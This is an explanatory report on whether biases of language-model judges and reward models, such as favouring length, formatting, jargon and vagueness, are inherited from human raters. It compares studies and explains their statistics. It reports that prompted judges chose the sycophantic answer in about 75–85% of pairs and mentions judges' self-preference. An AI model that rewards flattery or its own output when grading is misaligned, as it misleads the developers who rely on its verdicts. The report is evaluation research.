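# Which biases of language-model judges are inherited from human raters

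## What would it mean for a judge to inherit a bias?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions. These companies, and the researchers who study their products, constantly need to know which of two answers is better. Asking people is slow and expensive, so they often ask another language model instead.

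Human graders may favour an answer because it is long, is neatly laid out, or agrees with them. Language models that grade answers can show similar biases, and a common explanation is that the models learned them from the human choices used in their training. This explanation claims both that models and people share a bias and that the models have it because people do. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

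### Judges, reward models and the votes behind them

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score answers or pick the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Their prompt for comparing two answers includes the user's question and both answers, and requires a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. They instruct the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence the result. Other prompts ask for a score on a single answer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, also describe yes/no and multiple-choice formats.

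For example, a user might ask how to descale a kettle. A four-sentence answer tells them to fill the kettle with water and vinegar, boil it, leave it for an hour, and rinse it out. One version of the answer is a paragraph, and the other is a bulleted list of the same four sentences in the same order.

A reward model has a narrower job than a prompted judge. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Engineers usually build one by taking an existing language model, the base model, and attaching a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They then train it on preference data, which are pairs of answers labelled with the one that a person, or another model, preferred. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chat model writes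 answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chat model more likely to write answers that score well. Where the difference does not matter, "preference model" means either a judge or a reward model.

In one early method of collecting labels, a worker talks with a model, sees two candidate replies, and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some teams use a scale with an even number of points, which rules out ties. Those training the reward model then commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". The workers generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023).

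The label records only which of the two replies the worker chose, not why she chose it, and both replies may be wrong. If she picked the bulleted kettle answer, the entry in the data looks the same whether she liked the layout or clicked at random.

The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry rule, which Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces to the matching of players in games. Each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

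P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Writing each strength as e^s, where s is a score that can take any value, and dividing top and bottom by e^s(A), gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the rule as a local approximation and does not claim that human values really are a single number.

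Engineers fit the model by adjusting it to reduce its average penalty across the pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. It is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores two points lower.

Suppose the data contain 100 pairs like the kettle pair, identical except for the bullets, and the workers chose the bulleted version in 60 of them. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the bulleted version a 60% chance of being chosen, which requires scoring it log(60/40), or about 0.41, points higher. In this simplest form of inheritance, the workers' mild preference for bullets becomes a 0.41-point bonus in the model's scores.

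### When is a reaction to a cue a bias?

A cue is a feature of an answer or its presentation that can sway a verdict without making the answer better. Length, citations and bullets can all act as cues, but they also often accompany real quality. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the example of product reviews, in which a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result. A finding that longer answers win more often is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself.

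The test is whether the verdict changes when the cue changes but the substance does not. Veitch and colleagues formalize this test. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been with the cue set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the cue if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two settings z and z′. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same condition to reward models, so that a model free of length bias gives the same score when only the length differs. An invariant reward model would give the two kettle answers the same score, and an invariant judge that has to choose between them would pick each about half the time.

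Two versions of an answer that differ only in the cue form a counterfactual pair. Such a pair is easy to write for bullets but harder for length, because extra words nearly always add content, or at least tedium. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) instead controls for length statistically in AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a model judge. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were exactly as long as the baseline's. To do this, it uses a regression to separate the contribution of length from that of the model and the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. The estimate depends on how well the regression works, just as a counterfactual pair depends on how carefully it was written.

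Even when two answers differ only in their bullets, someone has to decide whether the bullets should matter. A person standing at the sink with a kettle may follow a list more easily than a paragraph, in which case the bullets make the answer better. In an argument where each sentence depends on the one before, bullets can remove the connections and make the text worse. Veitch and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it depends on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave that judgement to the analyst and the particular use. Votes can show that a rater reacts to bullets, but calling the reaction a bias also requires a judgement that layout should not count for that question.

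### How the two sets of votes can differ

Suppose a researcher collects 100 counterfactual pairs like the kettle pair, shuffles the order within each, and gets one vote on each pair from a person and one from a judge. A rater indifferent to bullets would choose the bulleted version about 50 times. The counts below are invented.

| Relation | Votes for bullets, people | Votes for bullets, judge |
|---|---|---|
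| Equal | 60 | 60 |
| Amplified | 60 | 85 |
| Reversed | 60 | 30 |
| Absent in people | 50 | 75 |
| Absent in the judge | 60 | 50 |

In the first two rows, people and the judge lean the same way, so they share the bias. Even with equal totals, they can disagree on individual pairs, because the 60 pairs on which people chose bullets may not be the 60 on which the judge did.

A judge can amplify a human bias even if it learned the human preferences correctly. The reward model described earlier matched the human rate exactly and gave bullets a bonus of 0.41. If a developer uses it as a judge by always picking the higher score, and the bonus is the same in every pair, the bulleted version wins 100 times out of 100. The model's probabilities still match the workers' 60%, but its verdicts don't, because picking the higher score ignores how small the difference is.

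A reversed bias is the hardest to attribute to the raters whose votes are compared with the judge's, though those raters may not be the people who labelled the training data. Where people show no reaction, the judge's 75 needs an explanation other than imitation. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, is the obvious candidate for this row, because human raters seldom have answers of their own in the comparison.

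The last row shows that a gap between people and a judge does not prove the judge is defective. People are at 60 and the judge is at 50, so only the judge passes the invariance test. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that such gaps can reflect a bias in the model, a bias in the people, or a harmless difference.

### Shared is not yet inherited

If the workers and the judge each give 60 of 100 votes to bulleted answers, they share a bias, but the judge may not have got it from the workers. A shared bias is inherited if the judge has it because it learned from human labels. Calling the bias inherited therefore implies that if the workers had been indifferent to bullets, and the rest of the training had stayed the same, the judge would have given bulleted answers about 50 votes.

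Lambert and colleagues write that practitioners commonly assume the opposite, that the only preferences in a reward model are those in the data they collected for it.

The path from human label to score is longer for a prompted judge than for a reward model. Workers label pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the labels, a chat model learns to write what the reward model scores highly, and someone then asks that chat model to judge. Zheng and colleagues justify using such models in place of people on the ground that they "are often trained with RLHF" and so already match human preferences well. That is reasonable, but in its basic form this training rewards a model for writing answers that people like, not for judging answers as people do. A model that has learned to write in bullets may or may not favour bullets when it compares two answers written by others.

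Human labels can also produce a bias that the humans never had. Suppose no worker cares about bullets, but the writers who worked hardest on their content also tended to use them. Bulleted answers then win more often in the data because their content is better, and the reward model may learn to prefer the bullets themselves. On the kettle pairs, where content is equal, people would split 50 to 50 while the reward model would lean towards bullets. This bias comes from human labels, but it isn't inherited in the sense above because the workers didn't have it.

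Other routes bypass the human labels.

The first is the text from which the base model learned to predict language. If bullets are common in how-to pages on the web, a model may treat a bulleted kettle answer as the more natural one before any worker has labelled anything. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses "inherit" for this route, from base model to reward model, so the word does not always mean inheritance from raters. People wrote the web pages too, but what people write is different from what raters choose, and a bias that comes from the pages would remain after any change in the labels.

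A judge can also inherit bias from labels made by other models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller, sometimes for only part of the data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early system that took its helpfulness labels from people and its harmlessness labels from a model. A labelling model that favours bullets will pass that preference on. Human labels are often described as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as biased but not very noisy, a contrast repeated in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). Different workers' preferences partly cancel out, whereas one model applies the same preferences to every pair. For cues like bullets, however, how little bias human labels have is disputed. Human preferences can also enter through AI labels. Designers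 may write principles for the labelling model to follow, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that these can be specific enough to carry some of the designers' own preferences. The labelling model may also have learned from human labels, in which case the judge would inherit the human bias indirectly.

The judging task can also skew the verdict. Gu and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt can change a model's output. A judge told to look for "level of detail" might favour the bulleted kettle answer simply because its four steps are easier to count. Zheng and colleagues define position bias as a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and they suspect that it comes from either the training data or the way these models process text from left to right. If the bulleted version always came first, an experimenter could mistake position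 bias for a preference for its layout.

These influences may act in opposite directions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which studies models that predict the judgments of groups of people, separates errors caused by the coverage of the pretraining text from those caused by later training and the prompt, and says that the two may offset each other. A judge could therefore match the human figure of 60 by accident, if its base model has a strong bias towards bullets and its prompt counteracts that bias.

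In principle, one can tell the routes apart by changing one thing at a time. One could train two reward models from the same base model, one on the workers' labels and one on labels that favour bullets exactly half the time, and compare their votes on the kettle pairs. If the first gives bullets 60 votes and the second gives them 50, the labels caused the bias. If both give 60, the labels did not cause it, and the next thing to change is the base model. For a prompted judge, the easiest thing to change is the wording of the prompt. Outsiders can seldom make the other changes to a commercial model, because they would need its training data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

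## How can people and judges be compared on the same cue?

There are two main ways to compare people and judges on one cue. A researcher can write counterfactual pairs, show the same pairs to people and to models, and count the votes. A researcher can also take votes that people have already cast on ordinary answers and use regression to estimate which cues a judge values more or less than those people did. The first method gives better control over the cue, but the second uses answers closer to what judges grade in practice.

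### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

Writing hundreds of counterfactual pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. But language models tend to correct other flaws at the same time. Suppose a researcher asks a model to lengthen the original kettle answer and change nothing else, but the model also corrects a spelling mistake. If a rater then prefers the longer version, either change could be the reason.

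Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the rewrite. The model pads the answer, then shortens the padded version again. The researcher sets the original aside and compares the two rewritten versions, which both have correct spelling. Let y be the original answer, Re(y, 1) a rewrite that adds the cue, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that removes it, and R the reward model's score. The two ways of measuring the effect of the cue are

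One rewrite: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

Two rewrites: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

If the original already has the cue, the model removes it first and then puts it back.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a cue whose true effect they knew. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel, assuming that a review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, though it had not been asked to, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes starting with a vowel seem to lower the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite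 estimate stayed near zero however many errors they added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues ran a similar test on length, using a classifier that detects positive sentiment in place of a reward model. As they made long reviews in the data more likely to be positive, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero. The simple comparison also gave much larger length effects than double rewriting on several leading reward models. The researchers suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from such comparisons.

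The average of the double-rewrite differences equals the true effect of the cue under two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of side change whether it adds or removes the cue. The reward model must also score those side changes separately from the cue, so that a spelling mistake lowers the score by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. Reber and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions always hold.

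### Five cues, seven models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting to compare models with people on five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

Each cue had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they took 78 human-written questions about language-technology research and generated 22 more, reasoning that scientific questions need specific answers. GPT-4o wrote the first answer to every question and both rewrites, so a judge's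 preference for GPT-4o's writing would favour neither version much.

Three people voted on each pair of answers. Each chose one answer or a tie and gave a short reason, and the majority decided the result. For four of the cues, the raters were paid online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors voted on those, knowing which cue they were testing.

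Bharadwaj and colleagues then ran the pairs through four reward models, two built on Google's Gemma models and two on Meta's Llama models. All four were trained on the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. They also prompted three commercial models available in 2025 to act as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers calculated two numbers for each cue. For pair i, let Δsᵢ be the score of the version with the cue minus the score of the other version. Let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true, and 0 when it is false. Over N pairs,

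Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

Miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − 1[most raters prefer the version with the cue in pair i] |

A model's skew is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the cue, and human skew is the share in which the majority of human raters chose that version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. For a prompted judge, the preference is taken from its choice instead of from the difference between two scores.

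Read literally, the second formula counts a human tie as a vote against the cue, but the published human figures suggest that the researchers left ties out. The figures are 33.7% for length and 20.9% for jargon, which match 30 of 89 pairs and 19 of 91. Those totals are the pairs left after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes.

| Cue | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Reward models' miscalibration |
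|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About equal to the models' | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Below 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Above 50% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the models' | About 61% | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Similar, a little lower | 40.6% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five cues. The limit for length in the table is calculated from that average and the figures for the other four cues.

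People and reward models both strongly preferred structured answers. People usually chose the shorter version of an answer, while the models more often chose the longer one, so the length bias is reversed. The models chose jargon in slightly under half of the pairs, so on average they were close to indifferent, and the gap arises because people avoided it. Telling whether a model is drawn to a cue therefore requires the skew as well as the miscalibration rate.

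The prompted judges also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

### Equal skew can hide disagreement

Suppose people choose the padded answer in 50 of 100 pairs and a judge also chooses it in 50, but only 30 pairs are in both sets.

| | Judge chose padded | Judge chose plain |
|---|---|---|
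| **People chose padded** | 30 | 20 |
| **People chose plain** | 20 | 30 |

Both skews are 50%, so a comparison of skews alone would suggest a perfect match. Yet people and the judge made different choices in 20 + 20 = 40 pairs, and the miscalibration rate is 40%. In general,

Miscalibration rate = people's skew + judge's skew − 2 × (share of pairs in which both chose the cue)

The two skews limit how large or small the miscalibration rate can be, which matters when comparing cues. If people and the reward models each chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, they could have disagreed in at most 21%, because each rejected it in only 10.5%. A program that ignored the answers and picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree with people in about 19% of pairs. The reward models' 12.6% is lower, but less impressive than it looks beside the 39.4% average.

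The jargon result looks worse under the same calculation. A program that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 48.5% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than 50%, so their choices did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept, at least on these 91 pairs.

### How often do the raters disagree with one another?

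The miscalibration rate treats the majority of three raters as correct, but three people can easily be unrepresentative. Suppose that in every pair there is one version that most people would prefer, and that each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. The majority picks it if all three raters do or if exactly two do, which happens with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

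A judge that always picked the version most people prefer would still disagree with the recorded majority of three raters in 10.4% of pairs. A fourth rater as reliable as those three would disagree with it in about 26%, so a judge with a miscalibration rate of 26% would match the majority about as well as another person would.

Whether 80% is realistic depends on the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how far their raters agreed. After removing ties and fully split votes, they counted a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3, then took the average. The lowest possible score is therefore 67%. Three raters choosing by tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%. Three raters who were each right 80% of the time would score 84%. The last column below follows from the published rates.

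| Cue | Pairs counted | Agreement rate | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | 56 |
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | 40 |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | 19 |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 14 |

Agreement reaches the level of the 80% example only for vagueness, where the raters were the authors. On length and sycophancy, raters agreed less often than coin tosses would, though the chance level would be somewhat lower if the two-to-one pairs include some in which the third rater voted for a tie. The majority for any one pair on these two cues is therefore close to arbitrary, and the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy may reflect that more than any fault in the models.

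The human skew on length is more reliable than the individual verdicts, because errors partly cancel over many pairs. People chose the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Chance would not readily produce a result that far from half. Majority voting also exaggerates a preference. If every rater chose the longer version 39% of the time, majorities of three would choose it about 34% of the time. Individual raters may therefore dislike length less than the 33.7% in the table suggests, and comparing that figure with a model's single votes makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is.

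### Regression on ordinary votes

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* avoids rewriting altogether. Its statistical model, Bridge, assumes that people's votes depend on a hidden human score. For a single answer, the score measures how good people find it. For a pair, it measures how strongly they prefer the second answer to the first. The judge has a hidden score of its own, which is a multiple of the human score plus a contribution from each cue:

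Z(judge) = β × Z(people) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x measures a cue, such as the number of words or the amount of bold text. For a pair of answers, x is the second answer's value minus the first's. The multiplier β measures how strongly the judge's score follows the human one, and each γ is the weight on a cue.

A positive weight means the judge scores answers with the cue higher than the human score alone would predict, so it favours the cue more than people do. A negative weight means it favours the cue less. The sign alone doesn't show whether the cue raises or lowers the judge's score. For example, if bullets add 0.5 to the human score, β is 1, and the weight on bullets is −0.3, then bullets add 0.2 to the judge's score. The weight is negative because bullets raise the judge's score less than they raise the human score.

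Even with a weight of zero, a judge can amplify a human bias if β is greater than 1. In the earlier kettle example, people chose the bulleted version 60% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.41. With β equal to 2 and a weight of zero, the judge's bonus is about 0.81, and it chooses bullets 69% of the time. This report calls that an amplified bias, but it doesn't appear in the weight because the judge also doubles its response to everything else that people value.

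Nobody can observe the human score directly, so the researchers work back from the judge. They first find the probability of each possible verdict. For some judges they read it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the verdict, and for others they run the judge 50 times and count. They convert these probabilities into Z(judge), using a version of the logistic rule that allows for ties. Rearranging the equation gives

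Z(people) = (Z(judge) − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β

They then choose the β and the weights that make the recorded human votes most likely. In effect, this checks whether people's votes still vary with the cue among answers that the judge scores equally. If β is positive and people tend to choose the longer of two answers with equal judge scores, length gets a negative weight.

The researchers fitted the model to 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, a benchmark in which people grade answers on a five-level scale. They used six judges and began with 47 measured features. They merged closely correlated features and rescaled the results so that each weight describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. They also corrected for the number of tests, because with so many weights, some would otherwise look significant by chance. In the fitted model, all six judges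 gave length less weight than people did.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* describes its weights as "descriptive associations rather than causal effects", so they don't show that adding words to an answer would widen the gap between a judge and people. The researchers never changed the length of an answer to see how the votes moved, and longer answers are often better. If people notice that the longer answers are more complete, the judge misses it, and no feature measures completeness, length gets a negative weight even though neither people nor the judge care about length itself. Padding an answer would not reproduce the difference, because padding doesn't make an answer more complete. The paper's main stated limitation is the risk that its assumed equation is wrong or omits something important.

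Its main text gives no rate of disagreement among people. Such a rate would be hard to obtain for Chatbot Arena, because only the user who asked the question votes, so there is no second vote to compare it with. Unlike the miscalibration rate, Bridge treats votes as probabilistic, so it doesn't count every odd vote as a fault in the judge. But it can't distinguish a user with unusual tastes from one who clicked carelessly.

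### Other ways a comparison can mislead

To be compared on the same cue, people and judges must at least vote on the same items. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a large test of judge biases that doesn't meet this requirement. They started with pairs that people had already labelled, 500 for each type of bias, and added a cue such as an authoritative-looking citation. A strong model then checked the altered pairs, and they removed those in which the change had reversed which answer was better. They look for bias only where the judge was right before the change, which separates bias from ordinary errors, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36 because of bad arithmetic. However, people voted only on the original pairs, so if a judge changes its verdict after the citation is added, the test can't show whether people would have changed theirs.

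People and judges may receive different instructions even when they rate the same items. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their human raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses". They asked the judges only which response was better, and gave the reward models no instructions. The mention of formatting may have increased the human preference for structure, the only cue on which people and reward models matched closely.

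Cues also tend to occur together. The Bridge researchers merged correlated features, which makes the estimates more stable but means the effects of features within a group can't be separated. Counterfactual pairs are meant to avoid this problem but don't always. In the example of vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer has bullet points and headings, while the other is in prose. Their reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the pairs designed to test structure, so the models' apparent preference for vagueness may be partly due to the bullet points.

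A rewrite can also change the substance of an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a sentence saying that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, and the stress hormone cortisol. It also weakens the claim to say that people "may" benefit. A reader could prefer either version for reasons other than length. Rewriting twice doesn't solve this. A model adds material when it lengthens an answer and removes material when it shortens one, so the side change depends on the direction of the rewrite, contrary to the method's first assumption.

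Checking for such changes requires the exact instructions given to the rewriter. Bharadwaj and colleagues publish theirs, but the instruction listed for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing agreement with the user. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the answers meant to be unstructured may have kept much of their structure.

The last difficulty is that people may not share a single preference with which to compare a judge. If 50 raters always choose bullets and 50 never do, their pooled skew is 50%, the same as that of 100 raters who don't care. A judge that is indifferent to bullets would match the pooled figure but not the preference of any rater in the divided group. Real raters can be divided in this way too. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, traced most disagreements in human preference data to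 unclear tasks or the style of the response, which challenges the common assumption that they are simple noise. Prolific, the company through which Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited their online raters, tried to predict from the conversation alone which answer a person would pick. Using length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores from a model judge, it could not get beyond about 66% accuracy. The company suspects that differences between raters account for much of the rest.

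A researcher needs many votes from each rater to tell whether a group is divided or indifferent, but Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each online worker at most three votes per cue.

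## Do judges favour length and formatting more than people do?

Published comparisons disagree about length. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) found that a model judge rewards long answers more than people do, but *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* found that all six of its judges reward them less than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), Llama 3.3-70B usually preferred the longer of two answers with the same facts, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. The three studies used different answers and statistics, and only the Bridge study compared people's and judges' reactions to length on the same answers.

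### What a longer answer is worth

Polyrating applies the Bradley-Terry rule to whole chat models and gives each one a rating, as in chess. Dekoninck and colleagues also include features of the answers, such as length. If the longer answer wins more often than the two models' ratings predict, length gets a positive coefficient. They fitted the system to public votes from Chatbot Arena and to a model judge's votes from the WildBench benchmark.

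On average, length added 41 rating points with people and 48 with the judge. At the time, 50 points separated the best model in the Arena from the tenth best. The advantage in a single vote is modest, since by the formula printed in the paper, a 41-point lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to just under 53%. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, it would raise the chance to about 56%.

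These averages understate the difference between the judge and people, because they depend on how much the paired answers differ in length as well as on how strongly raters react to length. The length feature is the base-10 logarithm of an answer's length, and its coefficient is 131 for people and 252 for the judge. Doubling an answer's length raises the logarithm by 0.301, which adds about 39 points with people and 76 with the judge. Dividing each average by its coefficient shows that paired answers typically differed in length by a factor of about 2 in the Arena, where people rated them, and 1.6 in WildBench, where the judge did.

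A rater who votes consistently gets larger coefficients on every cue than one who often votes at random, so the judge's stronger reaction could be partly due to consistency. Consistency can't explain all of it, because the judge's coefficients for formality and readability were smaller in size than people's. A more serious problem is that people and the judge voted on different questions, answered by different sets of models. Extra length may have been more useful on WildBench's questions than on the Arena's.

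The Bridge study avoids this problem because people and judges rated the same answers. A negative weight there means the judge favours a cue less than people do. The length weights ran from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on Chatbot Arena, and from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench. All twelve length weights remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

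The weights are hard to compare between judges because each is in units of that judge's own score, so a judge whose scores vary widely gets larger weights on everything. GPT-4.1-nano's length weight is nearly four times GPT-4.1's, but its weights on creativity and bold text are also three to four times as large, so it does not necessarily favour length four times as much.

The Bridge paper also divides the Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. It finds no significant gaps on the technical questions and suggests that people and judges differ mainly on subjective material. Its length figures don't support this, because GPT-4.1's weight was −0.60 on technical questions and −0.55 on the others. The technical result probably lost significance because the split left fewer questions in each group, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

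### Random error can look like a dislike of length

Bridge's equation has no term for random error in the judge's score, so it can produce a negative length weight for a judge that values length exactly as people do.

Suppose each unit of length adds 0.5 to the human score, and the rest of the human score varies for other reasons. A judge's score equals the human score plus random error, and the error varies as much as the part of the human score that length doesn't explain. Now take two answers of different lengths that this judge scores equally. People will tend to like the longer one more, because length still carries information about the human score that the judge's noisy score has lost. The best prediction of the human score turns out to be

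Z(people) = 0.5 × Z(judge) + 0.25 × length

Rearranging this into Bridge's form gives

Z(judge) = 2 × Z(people) − 0.5 × length

The regression would give a length weight of −0.5, even though the judge has no length bias relative to people. Real judges make errors that people don't share, so this effect probably accounts for part of the negative weights. The published results don't show how much.

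The Bridge paper tested whether its method recovers a known bias. It used GPT-4o-mini to simulate human ratings, ran the model again as the judge, and lowered the judge's score in proportion to the response's bold and italic text, its headers or its lists. Each time, the weight on the altered feature fell by exactly 1, as it should have. But the same model supplied both sets of scores, so the test contained little of the random disagreement found between a real judge and people.

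Their six judges are similar. On Chatbot Arena, each judge's length weight is between 1.5 and 1.7 times its creativity weight. The researchers take this as a sign that judges inherited common biases from similar training data and methods. However, the similarity is weak evidence of inheritance, because they compared all six judges with the same human votes. If people reward something in long answers that no judge detects, every judge will differ from them in the same way, whatever its training.

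### Single answers and whole leaderboards

Much of the earlier concern about judges and length came from leaderboards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reported that removing the estimated effect of length brought a judge's ranking of chat models closer to the human ranking. Dekoninck and colleagues offer their own result, that the judge overvalues length, as the explanation.

Bridge repeats the analysis with GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, and again finds negative length weights, −0.90 on Chatbot Arena and −0.49 on BigGen Bench. It suggests that the conflict arises because AlpacaEval compares models' average results over many questions, whereas Bridge compares individual answers.

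Both results could be correct. Suppose one chat model habitually pads its answers, another doesn't, and both sometimes add a useful paragraph. Suppose also that a judge overvalues the padding and undervalues the useful paragraphs. If the useful paragraphs cause most of the variation in length from question to question, the judge will seem to favour length less than people do. Over hundreds of questions, the two models' useful paragraphs roughly cancel out but the padding remains, so the judge ranks the first model too high. Correcting for length would then improve the ranking.

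This account doesn't reconcile Bridge with Polyrating. Polyrating gives each chat model its own rating, which includes the effect of the model's habitual wordiness, so the length coefficient reflects how its answers vary in length from one question to the next. If the account were right, that coefficient should have been smaller for the judge than for people, but it was nearly twice as large.

Formatting might explain some of the remaining difference. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. Polyrating doesn't measure formatting, so its length coefficient includes raters' preferences about the formatting that comes with length. Bridge measures bold text separately and finds that, on Chatbot Arena, judges favour it more than people do. Including that preference in the length coefficient would overstate how much more judges favour length than people do, which could explain part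 of the conflict.

The bold-text effect is too small to reverse Bridge's result, though. The weights for length and bold text both describe a one-standard-deviation change, and an answer one standard deviation longer can be expected to have at most one standard deviation more bold text. For each of the six judges, the bold-text weight is at most slightly more than half the size of the length weight, so adding it in full would still leave every judge favouring length less than people do.

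AlpacaEval corrects for length by setting the length term to zero. If people prefer longer answers, a judge that ignores length may agree with them less than it did before the correction. The Bridge paper argues that anyone who wants a judge to match people should correct it towards the human preference, whatever that is, and not towards indifference.

### When the extra words are padding

Longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information. Soumik tried to separate length from information by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 short answers, then expand each with more detail and elaboration but no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges then chose the longer answer, the shorter one or a tie.

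The score in the table is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. With 50 pairs, Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter, and Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter one six more times. For the middle column, the judges were also told to reason step by step. For the last column, they were given that instruction and a scoring rubric, and they judged each pair in both answer orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the pair counted as a tie.

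| Judge | Plain prompt | With reasoning | With reasoning, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, three judges clearly preferred longer answers. The evidence that Claude prefers shorter ones is thin. Tossing a coin for all 50 pairs would often produce a difference of six, although the result would be more convincing if Claude called most of the pairs ties. Soumik's introduction claims a negative length bias in all five judges, which contradicts these figures. That claim may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis that did not separate an answer's length from its position in the prompt.

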